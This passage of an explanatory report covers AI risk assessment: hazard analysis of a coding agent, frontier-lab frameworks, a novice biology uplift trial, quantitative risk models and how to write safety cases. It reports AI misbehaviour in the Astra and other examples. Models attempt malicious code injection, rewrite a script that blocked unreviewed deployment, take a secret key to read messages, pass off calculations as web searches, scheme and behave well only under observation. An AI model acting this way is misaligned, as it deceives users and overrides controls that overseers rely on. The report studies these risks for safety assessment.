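| A thief uses a stolen account to plan a biological attack | Probably not, if the analysts think only about coding | Yes |
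| The model greatly speeds up AI research | Probably not, since the customer would see the product working well | Yes |
| The agent writes the same subtle flaw into the software of thousands of firms | Probably not, since the analysis covers one firm | Probably not, since the flaw is a mistake and no ability threshold covers it |

Both assessments find the hazard in the third row, but neither is enough on its own. The first safety requirement assumes that the agent cannot break the program that checks its messages. That assumption is reasonable for a mediocre model but poor for one at OpenAI's Critical level, and the developer can find out which kind it has only by testing the model's ability. But a high test score does not show whether somebody has left an administrator's key on the test computer.

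The setting can also change how often the same model misbehaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports simulations in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model hard cybersecurity exercises and left internet access on, as if by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to get harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real work. Even so, the rate fell sharply when the instructions stated the limits more clearly, and an engineer would start by writing down such limits.

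The two starting points overlap, because STPA also begins with a list of outcomes. Analysts could put "thousands of people die in a biological attack" at the top of that list and work back to the stolen password, but analysts working on a coding product for a paying customer are unlikely to think of it. In practice, the starting points differ in how bad an outcome must be to count, whose losses count, and whether people search for the path to harm in the model's abilities or in everything around the model.

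### What AI companies publish about their methods

Mylius found that none of the frameworks Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had published by 2025 described a systematic way to find hazards. The companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. Mylius concludes that a safety case based on these methods cannot give high assurance, because nobody can be confident that the methods have found every significant risk.

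STPA does not meet that standard either. The analysts choose the losses and draw the control structure, and they can leave something out of both. But STPA leaves a record, so a reviewer can see, for example, that nobody considered the administrator's commands, and send the analysis back. A workshop may leave only its conclusions. The companies may also have done more than they published.

Ziosi and colleagues similarly found that many of the frameworks concentrate on a model's abilities and tendencies, and pay less systematic attention to the tools it has and the setting in which people use it.

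Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for justifying a finished model instead of following it from design to retirement. Starting early matters because many of the best remedies are available only before the model is finished. Developers can filter the training data, for example, and before anyone builds a new type of model, managers can ask whether people will be able to follow its reasoning. For the coding agent, an early analysis might lead to two agents, one that reads the web but never sees the repository, and one that reads the repository but has no internet connection. A team that starts its analysis after the firm has signed the contract will probably end up with a filter instead.

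Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing a safety case by stage. Clymer and colleagues tie theirs to a "deployment window", and researchers at the AI Security Institute have suggested a separate case for the early phase of training. Feakins and colleagues argue that both divisions make it harder to see how a decision at one stage affects the risk at another. They also ask whether a badly specified model goal becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. An engineer would want to record the defect in the hazard log, the running list of hazards and what people are doing about them, even if it had only wasted an afternoon of one customer's time.

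Part of this criticism fits AI development poorly. A company trains a model and then builds it into many products, some of them unplanned when training starts. Nobody could have worked out the coding agent's hazards at that stage, because they depend on the firm's keys, folders and approval rules. The criticism is stronger for hazards that come from the training itself, and OpenAI accepts much of it in its September 2026 proposal for safety documentation before further training runs.

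### Objections to starting from the deployment

The Frontier Model Forum objects that a general-purpose model has no clearly defined use. This objection is harder to answer because the system's boundaries also shift as one company trains the model, a second adapts it and a third builds it into a product. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to record how these pieces depend on one another or who is responsible where they meet. Some advocates of the engineering approach partly accept the Forum's objection. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow calendar agent because they think it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for an agent with a wide scope.

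One way round this is to analyse products instead of models. NIST, the American standards agency, suggests "use-case profiles" for sectors such as finance and healthcare. A company that sells a chatbot, a coding agent and a medical assistant would then write three analyses, even if one model runs all three. This works less well when a company lets other firms build whatever they like on its model. The developer can describe its own side, such as who may open an account, what staff monitor and which tools it supplies, but each customer would have to analyse the rest. If anyone can download a model, its users could be anyone, and an assessor has little to derive hazards from except the model's abilities.

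Another objection is that the analysis can keep growing. The simplified control structure of the coding agent contains eleven commands. Each can go wrong in four ways, which gives 44 combinations to check, and three scenarios for each combination make 132 scenarios. A real product has far more commands, and they change with each update. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes methods like STPA as rigorous but labour-intensive, and presents a tool that uses a language model for part of the work. This tool can also make dangerous mistakes, so the paper applies STPA to it and derives 29 principles for governing it.

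Mylius answers that analysts can begin with the worst losses and stop when the returns diminish. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service, and an earlier analysis would probably have let the company prevent at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned reliability, so it shows that a small team can carry out the method but not that it would work as well for the safety of AI models. Developers can reuse much of the control structure when they swap in a new model, although their assumptions about what the agent can do may no longer hold.

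Starting with the worst losses also partly answers a third objection, that rare catastrophes may get lost among common faults. A team with 132 scenarios, most of them about familiar leaks and outages, will find it hard to give enough attention to the one about a biological attack. Each scenario in an STPA is linked to a loss, so the team can sort the scenarios by severity and consider that one first. This only works if someone included the attack among the losses, so the case for a fixed list still applies.

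### Combining the two

Several researchers have tried to use both approaches. Despite their criticism, Feakins and colleagues build their sample safety case on the goal that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, which could have come from a company's framework. They take two hazardous events from the AI safety literature, a model's knowledge of weapons and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They then treat each event as engineers would, with controls and evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

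For further work, they point to the BIG argument, a framework for AI safety cases that Habli and other researchers at York published in 2025. They cite it for safety cases that continue throughout a system's life and analyse both the whole system and its components. In a coding product, the model would be one component among several.

Mylius suggests keeping capability thresholds and using STPA to check what they miss. Ziosi and colleagues credit another proposal to Wisakanto and others. In it, the assessor starts with a fixed list of an AI system's features, including its abilities, its knowledge and what its setting allows it to do, and traces paths from these to severe harm without fixing the outcomes in advance.

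OpenAI uses an experiment to account for the setting in which a model will be used. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes identifying details, deletes the older model's last reply and has the new model write another. It then searches the new replies for bad behaviour and estimates how common each kind will be after release. Because the conversations come from actual use, OpenAI does not have to guess what users will ask.

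OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before releasing one model, it registered predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across all the releases it studied, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Models seemed largely unable to tell the replayed conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified real traffic as a test 5.4 per cent of the time and replayed traffic as a test 5.1 per cent of the time, but it almost always recognised conventional tests.

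The method would also have revealed that GPT-5.1 had been using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to users as a search. This deception is trivial, but nobody would have found it by working from a fixed set of outcomes.

OpenAI tested Astra by replaying 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. A second model simulated the tools, so Astra could not damage anything real. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of OpenAI's published examples resemble hazards of the constructed agent above. In one, a user wanted to deploy an emergency change from unreviewed code, and Astra rewrote the script that blocked this. In the other, a user had asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running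 service and used it to read messages. Astra searched for passwords and keys more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although most other kinds of misbehaviour became rarer. A developer who saw only the lower total might not think to keep stray keys off the test computer.

OpenAI ran further tests in simulated workplaces, with email, sales software and deliberately ambiguous instructions. With the standard instructions about when to ask for the user's approval, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.0 per cent of cases, compared with 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts gains of this size with a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, where attacks on forbidden targets fell from 55.4 per cent to zero. It argues that Astra improved most where the tests resembled the incident OpenAI was trying to prevent. The comparison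 is somewhat selective, since without the approval instructions the workplace rate fell more than fivefold, from 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent for Astra. It is still a good reason to give more weight to tests that resemble ordinary use.

Those tests also have limits. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from its customers', so the Codex results are mainly evidence about internal use. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. Past conversations cannot show what people will try once a model can do more. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. An agent that attacked an outside computer once in a million tasks would probably not have done so in any of the 54,218 tasks. This is why OpenAI still runs tests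 aimed at particular severe risks.

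## Estimating how large a risk is

Tests for severe risks measure what a model can do, but the size of a risk also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed, and how much harm each success would cause. AI companies start with the model's ability because it is the easiest factor to measure, and they usually judge the others without assigning numbers.

### Ruling a threshold out

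A company begins with quick tests that it can run on every new model, such as specialists' questions about laboratory problems. A low score on a well-run test is good evidence that the model is below the threshold, because a model that cannot answer the questions could hardly guide a novice through the work. A high score is weaker evidence that the model has reached the threshold. It shows only that the model has some of the necessary knowledge, and the novice would still have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the laboratory work.

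If the score is too high to rule out that the model has reached the threshold, the company needs more expensive evidence. Specialists can try to get dangerous help from the model, a practice called red-teaming. Outside organisations can run their own tests, and researchers can run a trial comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the more realistic tests are often slow and expensive, especially when they need many qualified participants, and that some create security risks.

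The company then weighs all the evidence. OpenAI calls this "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how sound each test was. Staff can therefore discount a test they know is flawed, but two teams could reach different answers from the same results and both claim to have followed the procedure. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its published tiers describe only what a model can do, so an outsider cannot tell what probability of harm the company would accept.

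### Why one test gives a lower bound

A model that completes a task during a test can do that task, but one that fails may also be able to, because the testers may not have found the way to make it succeed. They may have given it less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. Ziosi and colleagues add that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability.

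The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 2 per cent of attempts. Testers who give it ten attempts have an 82 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time. An attacker who can make 200 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success.

Testers can narrow the gap by working as hard as a determined attacker would, and by repeating the tests when better tools appear. They can also leave a safety margin by acting at a score below the one that worries them. The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin that allows for improvements after the test, for weak testing and for safeguards that attackers get round. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often have no such margin.

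A test score gives a lower bound on the model's ability, not on the harm it could cause. A model may know more than a test revealed, but a novice may still get much less out of it than the score suggests. A company that corrects only for weak testing can therefore still overestimate the risk.

### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

When OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold because it cannot show otherwise, it applies the stronger safeguards without claiming that the model has the dangerous ability. This is sensible when the safeguards have few drawbacks and a mistake could kill thousands of people. The drawbacks mostly affect legitimate users, such as a biologist whose harmless questions the model refuses to answer.

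Adding a filter is an easier precaution to take than halting development. A company that would have to halt has a strong reason to decide it can rule out that its model has reached the threshold.

The precaution also becomes less informative as models improve. Once every new model gets top scores on the quick tests, the company cannot show that any of them is below the threshold. It may then give the same label to a model that helps a novice slightly and one that helps a great deal. Telling them apart requires measuring how much each one helps.

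### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

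For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble part of the work of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each result came from. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, was one of the two funders. The researchers say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

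The main question, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people in each group would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent) did so. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. In the main analysis, none of the individual tasks showed a statistically significant difference either.

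The trial could have missed an effect of the models, because the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with the models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

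After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated the uplift for a typical task at 1.42, the ratio of a novice's chance of success with the AI models to the chance with only the internet. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74, which would mean the AI models made success less likely, to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the registered one because it was devised afterwards, but it uses much more of the data.

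The trial is a reason not to read too much into test scores. The researchers chose the models for their strong results on biology tests, yet participants often failed to get correct answers from them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Models have improved since mid-2025, people are getting better at using them, and specialised tools could make the models more helpful.

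### Putting numbers on a risk

Uplift is only one part of the path to harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the rest with a formula that other industries also use:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

Expected harm is the average over many years, most of which may pass without any attack. The modeller estimates it once for a world without AI and once for a world with it, and the difference is the risk that AI adds. An AI model could increase any of the three terms by encouraging more people to try, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making a successful attack worse. If an attack has several steps that must all succeed, the modeller multiplies their chances of success, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier steps have worked.

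The size of the risk also depends on how the company releases the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the AI-enabled harm by a factor for the form of release. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's service, less than 1 if the developer restricts access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model.

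A risk estimate is useful for a decision only if it can be compared with a level of acceptable risk. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, call this level the risk tolerance and prefer to state it as probability multiplied by severity. Where severity is hard to quantify, the tolerance could be a limit on the chance of a described event, such as a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

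Staff cannot measure that chance directly, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into two indicators that staff can measure. A key risk indicator measures the danger, for example by a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures the safeguards, for example by how many times a month users get round them. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would need a specified level of protection against theft, to keep the chance of causing more than $500 million in damage below 1 per cent a year. Once a company knows the tolerance and the model's ability, it can work out how strong the safeguards must be. If it cannot make them that strong, it pauses development.

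Company frameworks already pair abilities with safeguards, but Campos and colleagues found no developer that explicitly stated its risk tolerance in this way. Without a stated tolerance, nobody outside the company can check whether the safeguards are strong enough. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation, where the American regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

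A few companies have put other numbers in their thresholds. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the developer Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested rating a model high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later removed that measure for unknown reasons. Both numbers describe how much a model helps an attacker, not how much harm would follow.

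### Nine models of cybercrime

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes only a small number of publications on how to model AI-enabled risks. The most detailed attempt so far, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states.

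In one of the nine scenarios, criminals attack a small or medium-sized company for a ransom. Nine security experts estimated how each part of the attack would change if an AI could solve test problems of increasing difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each answer and sampled repeatedly from these distributions to produce a range of possible yearly losses.

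Repeating this for every kind of attack would have taken too long, so the researchers had a language model play five experts. By these estimates, AI available in October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine cases. Expected losses fell in the other two, state espionage and ransom attacks on large companies. The model's answers suggested that AI tools might slow down skilled attackers, but its ranges were narrower than those in the baseline, so the method may have caused part of the fall.

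Human experts and experts simulated by a language model both assessed the ransom attack on smaller companies. Their probabilities differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. As a result, the two estimates of how much AI increased the risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage.

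The baseline for cybercrime is uncertain as well. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Anterola and colleagues also applied their method to biological risk and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold.

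### A worked example

In an invented example, there are 20 attempted biological attacks a year without AI. Each has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 20 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 100 a year, with one successful attack every ten years on average.

If all the attackers could use a model with the uplift that Hong and colleagues estimated, 1.42, and nothing else changed, the expected toll would rise to 142 deaths a year. The interval around that estimate gives a range of 74 to 262 deaths.

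An attack involves more than one task, so a modeller might assume that the uplift applies to each of five tasks and that these uplifts multiply. The combined uplift is then 1.42 to the power of five, or about 5.8, and the toll is 577. At the top of the interval, the combined uplift is 123 and the toll exceeds 12,000.

Finally, suppose safeguards stop 90 per cent of the misuse. Nine in ten attackers then get no help from the model but can still attack without it. The safeguards therefore prevent 90 per cent of the deaths the model adds and none of the original 100.

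| Uplift | Expected deaths a year, no safeguards | Expected deaths a year, safeguards stop 90% of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 0.74, applied once | 74 | 97 |
| 1.42, applied once | 142 | 104 |
| 2.62, applied once | 262 | 116 |
| 0.74, multiplied over five tasks | 22 | 92 |
| 1.42, multiplied over five tasks | 577 | 148 |
| 2.62, multiplied over five tasks | about 12,300 | about 1,320 |

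If a regulator tolerated ten extra deaths a year, these safeguards would be good enough at an uplift of 1.42, where about four extra deaths remain, but too weak at 2.62, where 16 remain. If the uplift multiplies over five tasks, the safeguards would have to stop about 98 per cent of misuse even at the central estimate. The decision therefore depends on where in the interval the true uplift lies and whether it multiplies.

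The trial gives some reason to doubt that the effect multiplies across tasks. Multiplying 1.42 over the three core tasks would give 2.86, but the researchers' estimate for completing all three was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely explanation is that the few people who complete every task are unusually able and need less help. The highest figure in the table is also extreme because it assumes that the estimate is too low by the same amount for every task. But the trial left out parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody knows how much a model would help with those.

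The estimate depends just as much on what "stopping 90 per cent of misuse" means and on how many people attempt an attack. If this means that the safeguards block nine requests in ten, an attacker who can try again from new accounts has a 65 per cent chance of getting through within ten tries, assuming each try is independent. The example also keeps the number of attempts at 20. If the model encouraged twice as many people to try, the toll at an uplift of 1.42 would be 284 without safeguards, and most of the increase would come from the extra attempts. A trial that recruits volunteers and gives them tasks cannot measure how many more people a model would encourage to try.

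### What to compare the model with

Both the example and the trial compare the model with a world without AI, since the trial's control group could not use language models. A company about to release a model may care more about how much risk it adds beyond the models people can already use. If a rival's unprotected model already gives attackers an uplift of 1.42, releasing a second model with the same uplift adds nothing to the toll.

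Risk creep occurs when several companies reason this way. Suppose the original baseline is 100 deaths a year, and five companies in turn each release a model that makes an attack 7 per cent more likely to succeed than the best model before it. The first release adds seven deaths a year and the fifth adds about nine, so each stays within a tolerance of ten, but together they add 40. Measured against the original baseline, the second release would already have exceeded the tolerance.

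Some companies use both baselines at different points. In the framework versions that the Frontier Model Forum compared in 2025, Anthropic had a fixed baseline but, like OpenAI, could reconsider its safeguards if a competitor released a similar model without equivalent protection. Google's framework allowed lower security for a model that was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably caused severe harm. Microsoft and Amazon compared a model with the tools available at the time.

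It makes sense to measure risk against both a fixed baseline and the current one. The fixed baseline shows how much more dangerous AI has made the world, which a regulator needs to know to set a tolerance for the whole industry. The current baseline shows what one company's release would change. If a company reports only that change, it can truthfully call its contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

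### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use it to compare different kinds of risk. The worked example could mislead in this way because its arithmetic is exact, but most of its inputs are invented and the uplift comes from a single trial. A manager may be told the figure of 142 deaths without the range of 74 to 262. Whoever decides whether to multiply the uplift can also largely determine the result.

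One reply is that a company that releases a model accepts the risk that remains after its safeguards, whether or not it puts a number on that risk. Campos and colleagues argue that developers already set a risk tolerance through their choice of safeguards, in a way that most outsiders cannot see. Murray and colleagues add that it is hard to disprove a claim that AI will "significantly" increase damage. If forecasters instead predict a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, they can see that they were wrong and look for the reason.

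The reply shows that companies should state their assumptions, but writing an assumption down does not make it better informed. Staff who release a model may never have formed a view on the probability of an attack. The lack of recent biological attacks limits how high the baseline can plausibly be, but it also leaves forecasters with little to check their predictions against.

A rough estimate can be enough to compare two safeguards on the same model. In the example, safeguards that stop 90 per cent of misuse leave half as many added deaths as safeguards that stop 80 per cent, whatever the baseline. More precision is needed to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below one in ten million a year, the objective in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case. An error of a factor of ten in one input could reverse that conclusion, and the human and simulated experts on cybercrime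 differed by that much.

Companies can estimate a risk without giving a single figure. The EU's Code accepts verbal ratings, grids of probability and severity, and full probability distributions. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others to use bands that span orders of magnitude. A company could also publish its range with the assumption that affects it most. In the worked example, the range depends most on whether uplift multiplies, which a larger trial could test by measuring how many people complete the whole sequence.

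## Writing the safety case

Other people need to be able to follow a company's reasoning from its test results to its conclusion about risk, and look for mistakes in it. A safety case is a written account of that reasoning. Buhl and colleagues distinguish it from a file of relevant information and from a checklist of good practice, because its author must also explain why the information is enough. Most of the work is breaking one large claim into smaller ones until each can be checked.

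### A small case, step by step

In this invented example, a firm uses a coding agent to fix bugs in its own software. The AI company selling the agent wants to show that it will not leak the firm's confidential data.

The author starts with the top claim, which the whole case has to establish: "The chance that the agent exposes confidential data to outsiders is below 1 per cent a year." A claim such as "the agent is secure" would be useless because nobody could say what evidence would count against it.

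Next, the author states the setting in which the claim holds. In this example, one version of the model works on one firm's code for fifty engineers, and a separate program checks every message the model sends to the internet. If any of this changes, the claim lapses until someone reviews it.

Nobody can test the top claim directly without waiting years to see whether data leaks, so the author needs a strategy for splitting it. The author could split it by type of data or stage of the task, but instead splits it into four conditions that must hold to prevent a leak. Each of these sub-claims has its own evidence and at least one defeater, a reason the argument might fail even though the evidence is genuine.

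| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can send data out only in messages to the internet | An engineer's scan of the test computer's connections | The agent may copy a customer's record into the code it writes, and the live service may then publish it |
| Every confidential file carries the right label | A check of 500 files, picked at random, with no wrong labels | The files that nobody checked may include some wrong labels |
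| Once the agent has opened a confidential file, the program blocks messages to unapproved addresses | A test in which the program blocked all 10,000 forbidden messages | An approved address may belong to a public site, where strangers can read what the agent posts |
| The agent cannot switch the program off or get round it | Specialists tried for two weeks to make it do so, and failed | An attacker may have more time or better tools |

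The second defeater is more serious than it looks. If a check of 500 files finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. If the firm has 20,000 files, up to about 120 could have the wrong label, and one mislabelled file of customer records is enough for a leak.

An author can respond to a defeater by collecting more evidence, changing the system, narrowing the claim, or leaving it unresolved and saying so. For the labels, the firm could have a program scan all 20,000 files for names and card numbers. The first defeater shows that the sub-claim is false, so the author has to correct it and add a fifth sub-claim, that a second engineer catches any confidential data in the agent's code before the code goes live. If the author has no good answer to the attacker with more time, the risk owner needs to see that doubt in the case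 before deciding whether to accept it.

### Two ways to draw the argument

A safety case may have hundreds of claims, and readers easily lose track of which evidence supports which claim. Engineers therefore often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

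| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim and sub-claims | Goals | Claims | "Every confidential file carries the right label" |
| Setting | Context, attached to a goal | Usually part of the claim or a note beside it | One model version, one firm, fifty engineers |
| The step from one level to the next | Strategy | Argument | Splitting by what has to hold for the data to stay in |
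| Evidence | Solutions | Evidence | The record of the 500-file check |

The notations differ mainly in emphasis. A GSN strategy describes how a goal is split, while a CAE argument should explain why the items below a claim are enough to support it. A GSN solution must be a reference to data or results rather than a claim, so the spreadsheet of checked files can be a solution but "The labels are reliable" cannot. Authors can also mark a goal as undeveloped to show reviewers where work remains, or attach a separate statement of how confident they are in a claim.

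Feakins and colleagues draw their sample case in GSN and cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation. A diagram makes gaps in an argument easier to see, but a bad argument can still look neat when drawn this way.

### Where the top claim comes from

The top claim of a safety case can legitimately start from a risk list or from the deployment, and the choice leads to very different cases. An author starting from a risk list might claim that "the model cannot give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat", while one starting from the deployment might claim that "using the coding agent at this firm does not cause unacceptable harm to the firm, its customers or anyone else".

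The claim from the risk list is about the model, so the developer can support it largely with tests of the model's abilities and reuse it for every product that runs on the same model. Because the claim from the deployment depends on passwords, permissions and people, most of the evidence has to come from the firm, and a second customer would need a new case. Each case misses some hazards that the other covers.

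Each claim also needs a supporting claim that nothing has been left out. With a risk list, the author has to argue that the list covers every severe harm that matters and that a model below the thresholds is safe enough. With a deployment, the author has to argue that the search for hazards was thorough. These claims are the hardest to support because the evidence for them is mostly a record of how carefully people looked.

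The wording of the top claim also determines how severe a harm must be for the safety case to address it. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues count billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as a catastrophe. A case that establishes only that no catastrophe will happen does not rule out an accident that kills 200 people. One remedy is to make the top claim "the system is acceptably safe as this firm uses it" and put claims about both catastrophes and smaller harms beneath it.

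### Arguing that the model cannot do the harm

The simplest argument, which researchers call an inability argument, is that the model is unable to cause serious harm even if someone tries to make it do so. Most safety frameworks implicitly rely on this argument when they let a developer release a model that stays below their thresholds.

Buhl and colleagues sketch such a case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which anyone with a free account can use. Experts first set red lines, which are abilities the model would need to cause the harm. The developer then argues that the model crosses none of them. The evidence consists of a report on how the developer identified the risks, a record of the expert consultation, the test program and its results, a report by outside red-teamers, and a forecast of how much the model could improve after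 release through better tools.

The sketch includes a safety margin for a year of expected improvement in tools and prompts, and for further training about a tenth the size of the original. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim a case like it would be good enough, even for near-future models.

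*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a template for safety cases about cyberattacks, using the claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) framework. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for placing evidence directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument in between.

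The missing step is the difficult one. Suppose a model fails every hacking exercise testers give it. The author still has to explain why it would also fail at a new kind of attack, for which nobody could have written an exercise. The explanation might be that any new attack requires certain basic skills that the model lacks. That would give a reviewer a claim to challenge, which a bare list of scores does not. The document is a template, though, and a developer who filled it in could supply the explanation.

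An inability argument stops working once models become capable enough. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber ability as Critical, so it could not honestly make this argument about cyberattacks. It would have to base its case on safeguards or the model's behaviour instead.

### Arguing that the safeguards hold

When a model could help someone do serious harm, the developer can argue that its safeguards stop enough of the people who try. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument of this kind.

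A developer writing such a case lists the ways of getting dangerous help out of the model, such as disguising a request, stealing a trusted customer's account, or stealing the model itself. For each one, the developer makes a sub-claim that a safeguard makes it rare or difficult. A further claim has to link that difficulty to the amount of harm. Suppose skilled testers need 100 hours to find a wording that defeats the filters. That effort might discourage most attackers, but once somebody posts the wording online, the next attacker needs only a minute. The case therefore also needs a claim about how quickly the developer notices and blocks a working attack.

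Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its completed and abandoned safety goals, describes evidence that could go into a safety case. The company had been paying outsiders to find ways round its biological weapons filters, and it built an automated system to do the same. It compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of filters, which made 24 combinations. The automated system beat the best human attempt in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

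This result is good evidence that Anthropic can now search for weaknesses more thoroughly. It is weaker evidence that the filters hold, because attackers could eventually build a similar attack. Listing it in a safety case under the claim "our safeguards are strong" would therefore be a mistake.

Testing a filter also cannot show that it is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced the filters in May 2025 but did not run them on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, a gap the company disclosed itself. A company usually knows more about its contractors than about the public, so the gap may have added little risk. But any argument that assumed the filters covered all traffic would have been wrong for eleven months. Stating "the filters run on all traffic" as a separate sub-claim would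 have made it clear that someone needed to check it.

### Arguing that the model can be trusted

A developer may instead argue that the model could cause serious harm but will not, because training has given it no dangerous aims. The evidence comes mainly from tests of how the model behaves when it has a chance to deceive or sabotage. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, trained models to reason about written safety rules before acting. This reduced the rate of scheming, or secretly pursuing other aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Feakins and colleagues read this as an implicit safety argument in which the developer accepts the remaining scheming as a residual risk.

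Whether 1 per cent is acceptable depends on how often the model has the chance to misbehave and what harm it could do. The percentage also means little if the model can recognise a test and behave well only when it is watched. An argument from trust must therefore include a small inability argument, showing that the model cannot fake its results.

A developer can also argue that it could monitor and restrict an untrusted model closely enough that any attempt at harm would fail.

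### Anthropic's sabotage case

The most detailed public attempt at such a case concerns Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. That October, Anthropic (2025) completed a report on the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report does not cover deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

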